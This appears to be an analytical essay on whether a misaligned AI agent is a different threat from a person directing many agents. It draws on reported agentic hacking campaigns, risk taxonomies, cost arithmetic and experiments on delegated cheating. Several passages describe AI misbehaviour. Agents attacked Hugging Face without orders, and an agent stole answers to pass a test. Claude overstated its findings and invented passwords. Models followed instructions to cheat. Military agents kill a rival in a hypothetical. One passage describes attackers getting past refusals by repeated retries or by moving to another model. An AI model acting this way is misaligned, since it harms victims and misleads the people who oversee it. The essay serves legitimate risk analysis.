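# Whether a malicious AI agent differs in kind from a malicious human directing many agents

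## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One person can run hundreds of agents at once, and agents can now find flaws in software and use them to break into computers. Researchers call it misuse when a person with harmful aims directs the agents, and misalignment when the agents attack without being told to. Whether these are two versions of one threat or two different threats affects where companies and governments should put their defences, because a defence built against criminals may or may not stop agents that no criminal directs.

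A criminal might rent access to an AI model, start fifty agents and tell them to copy a company's customer records. The agents would scan the company's network, find an outdated program, get in through it and copy the files. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide.

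The second case has a real example. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without any person ordering it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) mentions attempts by misaligned agents to hack government websites as well as companies.

A malicious AI agent and a malicious human directing many agents can look much the same to the people who run the servers. Their logs show fast probing, odd logins and files going out, but may not show whether a person wanted any of it.

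### Agents and their directors

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that runs in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, carries out each action the model writes, such as opening a page or running a command, and feeds back the result so that the model can write the next one. The loop ends when the model marks the goal as met, or when time or money runs out. Users often state the goal in ordinary language and leave the steps to the agent.

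The same loop lets one agent direct others if its tools include a command that starts new agents. The first agent splits its goal into pieces, starts an agent on each piece with written instructions, and reads the results. If one of those agents fails, the first agent can rewrite the instructions or start a replacement.

The director of a group of agents is the person or agent that sets the group's goal and assigns or approves its work. An agent collective, which the press often calls a swarm, is a group of agents that share information and divide work towards a common goal. Chains of direction can be long. A criminal might type one sentence to one agent, which then directs forty others that never receive a word from the criminal. The fact that no human carried out the individual steps of an attack therefore proves little about whether the attack serves a human's goal.

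### What "malicious" means of a person and of an agent

"Malicious" covers more than cruelty when it is applied to people. A thief who wants money and would prefer that the victim never noticed still acts maliciously, because the thief means to steal and knows the theft harms someone.

If "malicious" required hatred, the word would probably fit no existing AI agent, and the question would be settled by definition before anyone looked at the evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention, since it can also result from a badly specified objective or from training that generalises in an unexpected way. A malicious AI agent is therefore one that knowingly harms others in pursuit of an aim that no person gave it, even if, like the thief, it does not want the harm for its own sake.

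Much depends on what "knowingly" means. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) offer a way to use the word without first deciding whether machines have minds, by asking where the reason for the harm lies. Suppose a chatbot jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral. The reason lies in surroundings the system could not see, so the harm is a mistake. An "intrinsic" reason lies in the system or its training process, and the system could in principle predict it. The model may be unable to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. Shah and colleagues also count a system as misaligned if it deceives itself. Their example is a trading system whose training rewards profit and punishes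 insider trading only when it is caught, which might produce a system that "honestly" treats its fraud as legitimate.

The class of misaligned systems is broad enough to also include a lending model that marks down applicants from minority groups, which few people would call malicious. A malicious agent differs from the lending model because it pursues an aim. The lending model only scores forms, whereas an agent that breaks into a server has picked a target and kept working towards it. Malicious agents are therefore a small part of the class.

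It can be unclear whether a person gave an agent its aim. A user may give an agent a harmless goal, such as passing a test, and the agent may decide along the way to steal the answers from someone else's computer. The user supplied the final goal but had no part in the theft. Since the theft is what harms the victim, it makes sense to count a harmful intermediate aim like this as one that no person gave. A reader who looks only at final goals will find far fewer malicious agents, and perhaps none.

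### How misuse and misalignment came apart

The distinction between the two began partly as a division of labour among researchers. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or subverts someone else's AI, to undermine the security of others. They left unintended harm to the field of AI safety. They also set aside dangers that arise among actors without malice, such as competing groups that cut corners on safety to stay ahead of one another.

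A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the split between misuse and accident as the prevailing approach, but thought it left out causes they called structural. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky driving would make the car look worse than its rivals, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. To identify structural causes, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking whether a change in one actor's behaviour would have lowered the risk much. If another actor under the same pressures would have done the same thing, the cause is structural.

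In this scheme, the actor whose behaviour might change is a human being in both of the older categories, misuse and accidents. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing accidents requires a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. An AI system that works against its makers has no category of its own and counts as faulty equipment.

Six years later, Shah and colleagues listed four areas of risk, two of which involve an adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm that the developer did not want. In misalignment, it is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes such harm. The other two areas are mistakes, where the system does not know that it is doing damage, and structural risks. This list in effect splits the old category of accidents and treats part of it as the work of an adversary.

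They draw the line there because they group risks by the defences that work against them, and they hold that the defences against bad human actors differ greatly from those against bad AI actors, although both include monitoring. To prevent misuse, a developer guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and restricts dangerous abilities to vetted users. To prevent harm from misalignment, the developer first tries to train a model with no unwanted aims, using other AI systems to help people check its work. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider and limits what it can access.

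The *International AI Safety Report* divides the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and the report treats misalignment as something that makes this more likely. A misaligned agent therefore falls in the same category as a chatbot that invents facts. The two schemes agree about malicious people, but the other scheme groups misaligned AI with enemies, while the report groups it with malfunctions. That difference is close to the question of whether a malicious agent resembles a malicious human.

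*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) still lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories, although the researcher Richard Ngo has proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

Both terms need a small adjustment here. Misuse is harm that a person intends and brings about with an AI system's help. Shah and colleagues add that the harm must go against the developer's wishes, but that condition would exclude a gang that trains its own model for crime, and the gang plainly belongs with other criminals who misuse AI. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developer and user did not intend.

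The *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways an AI system can acquire an aim that nobody intended. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want, and the system learns the stand-in. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were right without making the answers right more often. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

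### ChaosGPT and other mixed cases

Real cases do not always fit into one category. In April 2023 an anonymous YouTuber presented an agent named ChaosGPT, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023). The Decoder described it as a modified version of Auto-GPT, an early program for turning a language model into an agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It could browse the web, read and save files, execute code and exchange messages with other GPT agents. Its user had told it to act as a power-hungry and manipulative AI, with goals that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. Despite a warning of potential danger, the user had also switched on "continuous mode", which lets the agent keep taking steps without waiting for approval.

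ChaosGPT then did little, and no weapon resulted. Futurism reported that it planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and work out how to fit them into its long-term strategy. Under this plan, it would also need to use other GPT systems to reach its goal.

By the definitions above, this is misuse, and ChaosGPT was not a malicious AI agent, because a person gave it its aims. But the person gave it little else, and the weapons search, the article and the idea of recruiting help came from the agent's own planning. Its goals also included immortality, which would have given a far more capable agent a reason to keep running after its user got bored or tried to stop it. If such an agent had copied itself to other machines, arresting the user would not have ended the danger. Defenders would then have faced a problem that researchers usually discuss under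 misalignment, even though it began with a user's prank.

Official and academic definitions also allow for this mixture. The *International AI Safety Report* says that an AI system might undermine human control because someone designs or instructs it to, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recognises deliberate design as a route to loss of control but covers only the unintentional kind. Shah and colleagues imagine the reverse, where a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. They recommend using defences against both misuse and misalignment in such cases, and say that their risk categories are not mutually exclusive.

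In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. They also concede that many risks fit no single category, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks. Sorting incidents into two categories will therefore not settle whether the threats differ. Examining the mechanisms within the incidents is more useful.

### A working test

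Two threats differ in kind when one has a mechanism the other lacks and, because of that difference, a defence that works against one fails against the other.

Suppose a guest falls ill after dinner. The cause may be a poisoner's arsenic or a bacterium that grew in warm rice, and the first symptoms can be the same. Keeping the rice cold protects against the bacterium but not the poisoner, and finding out who hated the guest could help only if there was a poisoner. Only the poisoner has a motive, and this difference in kind calls for different defences. Ten poisoners instead of one would be a difference of degree, because the host would need more guards in the kitchen but not another type of defence.

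A difference of degree can be enormous without being a difference in kind. Brundage and colleagues made a comparable distinction between the expansion of existing threats and the introduction of new ones. Their example of expansion was spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends fraudulent messages written for one particular victim. This takes time and skill, and AI reduces both, so more people can do it to more victims. One of the new threats they named was a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, which people could not feasibly direct by remote control. Even there, a person with an aim launches the drones, so a threat can be new, and worse than anything before it, without differing in kind from human malice.

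The line between a difference in degree and a difference in kind is less sharp than the definition suggests. A defence that copes with five attackers may collapse under five thousand, but the test is whether more of the same defence would restore protection. Sometimes it would in principle, but nobody could afford enough of it, and then the distinction makes little practical difference.

The answer can also depend on who is defending. Shah and colleagues write from the position of a developer, who can retrain a model or close a user's account. A hospital under attack can do neither, but it can update its software and watch its network. An update that fixes a flaw fixes it for both kinds of attacker. So a mechanism might separate the two threats for a developer but not for a victim.

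Defences against malicious AI agents may also help malicious humans. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a criminal user too. They also argue that alignment need not have this effect in principle, so the conflict may come from particular techniques rather than from the two threats themselves.

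Sienicki and Sienicki write that misalignment and harmful human use "need not" share causes or safeguards, which leaves open whether they do. The answer depends on where the harmful aim comes from, how much agents add to one person's effort, and how readily they carry out orders that a human accomplice might refuse. It also depends on how alike the attackers are, what deters them, whom a court can hold responsible, and how harm passes from one agent to the next. The test can give a different result for each of these mechanisms and for each defender.

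## How AI agents multiply what one malicious person can do

AI agents increase what the person directing them can do without changing what that person wants. The size of the increase depends mainly on how much of the work still needs a human. In campaigns that security researchers described between November 2025 and November 2026, the human's role ranged from approving each stage of an attack to typing one short instruction at the start.

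### What the person supplies and what the agents do

A break-in at a company consists of many small jobs. Someone has to choose the company, find a weakness in its systems, get in, look for anything valuable, copy it and work out what it is worth. A skilled intruder used to do these jobs one after another, with software to help at each step. In newer campaigns, a person typically chooses the target and makes a few decisions along the way, and agents do most of the rest.

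In the autumn of 2026, the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky found separate campaigns in which a human picked the targets and set the goals, and a language model decided which commands to run (Help Net Security, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026).

In CrowdStrike's case, an espionage group linked to China, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX, a ready-made framework for penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do). A main agent assigned work to planners and workers, which kept a shared record of what they had learned and tried another route when one failed. The operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points and sometimes supplied useful material. When targeting a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a four-year-old file from the body's mail server, containing keys that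 the body had probably never changed.

In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, including some in which it had only moderate confidence. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgment that one operator could probably try more techniques against more targets at once than manual work would allow.

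Kaspersky's case, a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, shows more clearly where the time goes. The attackers broke into the first server by hand, looked around for about a day and then went quiet for two weeks. Once they brought in the agent, it secured their access and surveyed the machine within two minutes, and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it needed less than an hour to spread to other machines and copy a database. Most of the remaining delay fell between these bursts. The human attackers probably caused much of it, since they seem to have kept office hours. Help Net Security notes that the server controlling the attack restarted mostly during business hours.

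### From approval at each stage to one short instruction

Humans were more involved in the campaign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, an agent for programmers, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and gave permission at three points: before the agents moved from exploring a system to breaking in, before they used stolen passwords to go further, and before they took data out. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

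The agents also made work for their operators. Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time. But the agents also kept detailed notes throughout, so the operators could resume a campaign after a break, or hand it to a colleague, without reconstructing what had happened.

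By October 2026 some attackers had automated more of the sequence. The security company TrendAI examined servers from which an attacker had run CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool that divided the work among 44 agents, from the first survey of a target to the final report. The agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses in a short period that month, at least 16 of them in Japan. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* adds that each organisation got a report in the same format with its own log of evidence, which TrendAI took as a sign of a structured, automated process. The tool could also produce fake login pages in Japanese, although the attacker's working language was Chinese.

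The results were modest. TrendAI confirmed serious compromise at only some targets and found no evidence of successful intrusion at many others, according to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). TrendAI also described the agents' work in more detail than the operator's, so a person may have intervened more often than the automation suggests. More automation does not always mean more damage, since in a second case from the same investigation, a human attacker used a language model only to plan and to write tools, yet stole land records, business records, Windows passwords and email.

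Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found an attacker who had delegated far more. Fagerland was searching the internet for copies of Cairn, an open-source platform where AI agents divide up tasks and post their results on a shared board. About two dozen of the attackers' copies were open to anyone, so Fagerland could watch what the attackers did. The most prolific was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began on 25 September 2026 and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, about the length of two or three English sentences.

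By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters story, reports Fagerland's estimate that the AI use cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in. A successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected to it and got in through a control panel after hours of trial and error. This impressed Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience and had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision.

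But a break-in at a website does not always expose sensitive data. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had entered only a separate product support site.

Google's threat report of November 2026 describes an attack system that ran without human involvement between the choice of software to study and the attack. In September, Google's analysts had written that they had not yet seen criminals use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later they reported finding one, named exploit_agent, on a server that its owner had left exposed. It watches for security updates to popular web applications, works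 out which flaw an update repairs, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. Notes on the server were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

The harm such a system does is hard to judge from this finding, because Google did not give the number of victims. The server held stolen data, but Google did not establish that the system's own attacks had obtained it, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out. Agents without a supervisor can also fail. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the records of an agent running on a DeepSeek model and found no instruction from its operator after the first task. The agent picked a flaw, looked for systems that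 had it and failed to get into the one promising candidate. It then dismissed the whole product as a poor target and looked for a better one. The person still supplied the intent to break into something, but even the choice of victim was the agent's.

Much of this evidence, including the cases found by Fagerland and Google, comes from attackers who left their own servers open. Careful operators are harder to observe and may supervise their agents more closely or run them more effectively, so the known cases are probably not typical of the best-organised groups.

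### The limit that human time sets

A short calculation gives the most that agents can add to one person's output when human time is the bottleneck. Let T be the hours a person needs to attack one target by hand, and W the hours the person has. Working alone, the person gets through W/T targets. If agents take over everything except a share h of the work, each target costs the person only hT hours, so the person gets through W/(hT) targets. Dividing the second number by the first gives the multiplier:

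(W/hT) ÷ (W/T) = 1/h

This is an upper limit, since it assumes that the person never has to wait for the agents. The same reasoning is known in computing as Amdahl's law, which describes how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence.

Anthropic estimated that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort in the 2025 campaign. If every target needed that share of human work, the agents multiplied the operators' output by at most 5 to 10, and adding more agents would not have raised that limit. Checking the agents' claims lowers it. If humans do 10% of the work and checking adds work equal to another 5%, the limit falls from 10 to less than 7. A director who carries messages between agents is also a bottleneck, like the lone operator of 12 agents in Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*.

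The figure of 10 to 20% is only a rough stand-in for h, because it estimates the human share of tactical operations rather than of hours. Anthropic based the estimate on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests. Its own examples suggest a smaller human share. In one, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes, and in another, the agents worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest human times go with the shortest agent times, and the longest with the longest, the person supplied about 3 to 5% of the combined time, and the ceiling rises to somewhere between 20 and 30.

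Even that is not quite h, which compares the person's time with the time the whole job would have taken by hand. If an agent does in one hour what would take a person ten, the true h is smaller still. But the examples leave out the hours people spent building the framework, choosing targets and using what they stole, and including those hours would raise h. The time spent building the framework matters less as a campaign grows, because people only have to build it once.

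Counting operations can also exaggerate what the agents achieve. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that an intruder at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, more than 37 times as many. But if an expert would have skipped most of those commands as pointless, the number of successful break-ins rises by much less.

For the hacker whom Fagerland watched, h was probably very small. Nobody knows how long the hacker spent setting up the platform and looking through the results. If we guess that it took 40 hours, and that a skilled person would have needed the same 23 hours per successful break-in as the agents did, then 100 break-ins by hand would have taken 2,300 hours. The multiplier would be about 57, even without counting the time a person would have spent on the 1,100 sites that the agents failed to break into.

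As h approaches zero, 1/h grows without limit and human time stops being the constraint. Money is the most obvious next constraint. NorForge put the average cost of one task at about $5, including failures, and the average success rate at about 10% in the groups it studied, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026). One break-in would therefore take about ten attempts and cost about $50. At that rate, $10,000 would buy 200 break-ins and $1 million would buy 20,000, although the success rate would surely fall long before that, as the agents used up the weakest sites and other owners repaired theirs.

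Attacking harder targets costs more. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and Vapor Panda's planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. Underground shops sell access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security. At those prices, the intrusion would have cost between $140 and $35,000. In September 2026 Google's analysts still named the cost of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers, though some attackers avoid paying by running their agents on other people's accounts.

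Attackers with unlimited money would still face other limits. Criminals who want to profit from stolen card numbers or records have to find buyers and move the money, and spies need someone to read the documents they steal. Launching thousands of attempts also attracts attention. Google's analysts wrote that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the traces they leave in network traffic and code make the frameworks easier to catch.

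A malicious AI agent directing other agents would face these same limits from the start, because it would have no human work to reduce and would still need computing power, access to models and vulnerable targets. In this respect, a human-directed campaign becomes more like an agent-directed one as the human does less. The remaining difference is that a person who approves each stage has to sleep and may hesitate, which gives defenders time to notice the attack. A defence that depends on those pauses works against the 2025 campaign, but it would fail against a malicious agent or a human who gives one instruction and leaves the rest to the agents.

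### Known methods, faster and cheaper

Most of the evidence on methods suggests that agents have changed the quantity of attacks far more than their nature. In 2025 the spies relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools and invented little of their own. TrendAI found that the attackers in its three cases got in through outdated systems, exposed administration pages and unchanged default passwords. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, commented on the November report in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He said attackers still mostly go after known problems that nobody has fixed, but with much greater speed and scale.

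If that is right, the agents make a difference of degree. An updated server with a strong password resists a known attack whether one person tries it by hand or an agent tries it along with a thousand others. TrendAI accordingly gave defenders the conventional advice to know which systems face the internet, update them, close unneeded administration pages and protect passwords.

In October 2026 Nicholas Butts, Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, told NDTV that AI was not yet a better hacker than the best human, and that even the state-backed groups experimenting with it were far from that level. If AI doesn't give attackers superhuman skill, defenders face more attacks of a kind they already know.

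Butts's recent remark may not stay true for long. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated attacks that run without any human to appear within three to six months of its November report, and to become stealthier. The comparison with the best hackers also matters little to most victims. An online shop never had defences that could stop the best human hackers, and was safe mainly because they had more worthwhile uses for their time.

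Speed is a bigger problem for the argument. A company that installs security updates once a month may have been safe enough when attackers needed weeks to turn an update into an attack. If exploit_agent and its successors need only hours, the same routine leaves the company exposed for most of the month. The remedy is still to install updates, but much faster, and Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* argues that people can no longer keep up without AI. Small organisations may not be able to afford that AI.

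Updates cannot protect against flaws that have no fix yet. Google's analysts counted attacks on 22 such flaws in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. The count does not measure how many of those attacks involved AI. If agents prove responsible for much of the increase, it will be harder to argue that they only repeat known methods.

### Who can now attack

Cheap AI agents change who can do serious damage, even if each individual attack looks familiar. Running a large campaign used to take years of training or the money to hire people who had it, which kept most malicious people out. People with the training probably also had less reason to attack, since they could usually earn a good living lawfully.

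Between May and August 2026, CrowdStrike found an attacker in Indonesia who knew only the basics of security but gave Claude Code more than 800 "skills", ready-made instructions collected mostly from public websites. The attacker occasionally had to prod the model to keep trying, but still broke into several Indonesian government domains and some private companies, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*. CrowdStrike thinks that within 12 months attackers with little skill may run campaigns on the scale of organised criminals and state-linked groups, as Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reported. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

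Malicious people with little skill can rely on the skill of whoever built their tools. Experts publish frameworks, often for honest purposes, that anyone can then use. Cairn, one such framework, was not designed for hacking, according to its author. Others build such tools for sale. Google's analysts found a contractor developing a platform to run more than 100,000 social media accounts, using language models to imitate ordinary browsing before the accounts start posting political messages. The contractor planned to offer the platform to its own government and to foreign clients, who would not need to know how it works.

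Lower costs also make more victims worth attacking. If each attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, the attacker profits on average from any target worth more than a/p. With NorForge's figures, that threshold is $5 divided by 0.1, or $50. A hired hacker who charged $50 an hour and needed 23 hours would cost $1,150 even if every attempt succeeded. At NorForge's costs, an attacker could expect to profit from a small shop whose customer records would fetch $300, which is too little to cover the hacker's fee.

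The two effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people want to carry out a mass attack and 1% of them have the skill to do it. If agents raise that share to 20% and let each person attack ten times as many targets, the number of attackers grows twentyfold and the number of attacks two-hundredfold. The 1/h ceiling applies only to one person's output, so it can greatly understate the change for society as a whole.

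There are early signs of such growth. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in only part of October. An international investigation led by Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, found about a thousand servers that attackers had probably used for AI-aided attacks, many of them equipped with ARTEX. One of the centre's analysts cautioned that the use of AI in attacks is still at an early stage, according to LB.ua's *Японія виявила близько тисячі серверів які могли використовувати для кібератак* (2026). Counts like these may also rise because investigators have learned what to look for, and there may be far fewer attackers than servers, since one person can rent many.

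Inexperienced attackers make mistakes that experts would avoid, and some will get caught as a result. But even their failures take up defenders' time. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, people posted hundreds of AI-written attack programs that did not work, and security researchers had to test every one to be sure.

For someone who runs a single server, having more attackers is still a difference of degree, since the same update keeps all of them out. It matters more to the police, who cannot investigate 2,000 people as thoroughly as 100, and to anyone whose safety depended on being too small a target to bother with. Cheaper tools increase the number of human attackers because many people already have the motive and lack only the means. The number of malicious AI agents depends instead on how often AI systems come to pursue harmful aims that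 no person gave them.

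## Obedient agents in place of human accomplices

A person planning a crime too large to commit alone has always needed willing helpers. A gang that robs a warehouse needs people to switch off the alarm, load the goods and drive, and a buyer willing to take stolen property, while seizing a country takes thousands of people. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator depends on soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who may refuse to cooperate. They consider this dependence a significant safeguard against tyranny. AI agents that do whatever their director asks could weaken that safeguard, and could also free gangs from relying on human helpers.

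### The arithmetic of accomplices

Everyone who learns of a plan is a risk to it. Some refuse to join but know enough to go to the police. Others join and talk too much, or change sides after an arrest in exchange for a shorter sentence.

Suppose that a plan needs n people, each of whom independently refuses or informs with probability p, and that a single refusal or tip-off stops the plan. The plan then survives with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, a plan that needs three people has about an 86% chance of surviving. A plan that needs 14 is more likely to fail than succeed, and one that needs 50 has about an 8% chance of surviving.

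Real organisers can improve on these odds by recruiting relatives, threatening anyone who wavers and telling each person as little as possible. If such precautions cut p to 1%, the 50-person plan survives about 61% of the time. But they take effort and get harder as the group grows, partly because an organiser has a limited number of trustworthy relatives.

### Copies of one model

The formula does not hold for 50 agents that run on the same model, because they do not decide independently. They all had the same training, so a request that one copy accepts will probably work on the others. In the extreme case, where all copies respond alike, the 5% chance of refusal applies once to the whole group instead of 50 times, and the plan has a 95% chance of surviving rather than 8%. The similarity can also hurt the director, because a request that the model always refuses will fail with all 50 copies.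 Actual groups fall between full independence and identical responses, because model outputs are partly random and each agent gets a different task.

An agent's refusal is also less final than a person's. A human who turns a criminal down remembers the offer, but an agent that starts afresh usually has no record of the earlier conversation, so the director can ask again. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses 50 times in a row is again 0.95^50, or about 8%, but here the low probability helps the director, whereas it hurts the leader of a 50-person plot.

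The company that runs the model may notice, however. According to CybersecAsia, an operator known as knaithe tried to use Claude Code and OpenAI's models for hacking, but safety measures blocked the requests and the operator eventually lost the account. The company did what a reluctant accomplice might have done, but it had no control over DeepSeek. The operator ran the campaign on that model through open-source software, targeting more than 460 systems and breaching at least three organisations.

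### Experiments on delegated cheating

Researchers can measure whether agents obey more readily than people, at least for small misdeeds. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments to test whether people ask for more cheating when a machine will do it, and whether the machine complies.

In the first experiments, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time earned 60 cents. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Other participants delegated the reporting to a simple computer program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as "if the die shows two, report five". About half were honest when they chose example data for the program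 to learn from. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second study, where delegating was optional, about half of participants delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating. Turning a dial lets a person leave the lie to the machine instead of spelling it out in a rule. A director who gives agents a broad goal and never asks about their methods avoids the same discomfort. This probably matters most for people who think of themselves as honest, since a professional thief has little discomfort to avoid.

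The next experiments tested whether agents would follow instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more of it from machines. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and four language models. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused, although refusing cost them money. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines those meant for people.

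The difference between models and human agents was smaller in a tax experiment. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of requests for full cheating in the die task. Human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40% across the two tasks. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models may be more cautious about tax evasion because it involves well-known norms.

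The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour, but in the die task the three other models still mostly cheated. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's own instructions. A developer relying on such bans would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and write a ban for it.

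These results show that, with the same instructions and no special safeguards, the models were much more compliant than ordinary people. They can't be used to estimate how often an agent will help with a burglary, because the stakes were a few cents, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody had to keep a secret or work in a team.

Directors can also choose their agents, which may matter as much as how they instruct them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reviews earlier experiments in which people who could pick another person to divide money on their behalf tended to pick whoever would give the least away. (Its main finding is that delegating to machines can also make people more cooperative.) In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose human or machine agents by their record of past reports. People preferred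 dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

### AI henchmen and law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to its director and breaks the law whenever doing so serves the director's interests. A henchman would avoid crimes that might expose its director, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped, but it would have no respect for the law itself.

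A criminal would gain several advantages by directing an obedient AI agent instead of a human accomplice. The agent would face no prison sentence, so it would have less reason to testify in exchange for leniency. The criminal could erase its memory. The agent could also hide its crimes from the criminal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. The agents study the rival's travel plans, take control of a self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, while imitating the code of foreign hackers. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order. Research on AI-enabled coups also starts from the concern that AI agents could replace people who might refuse such orders.

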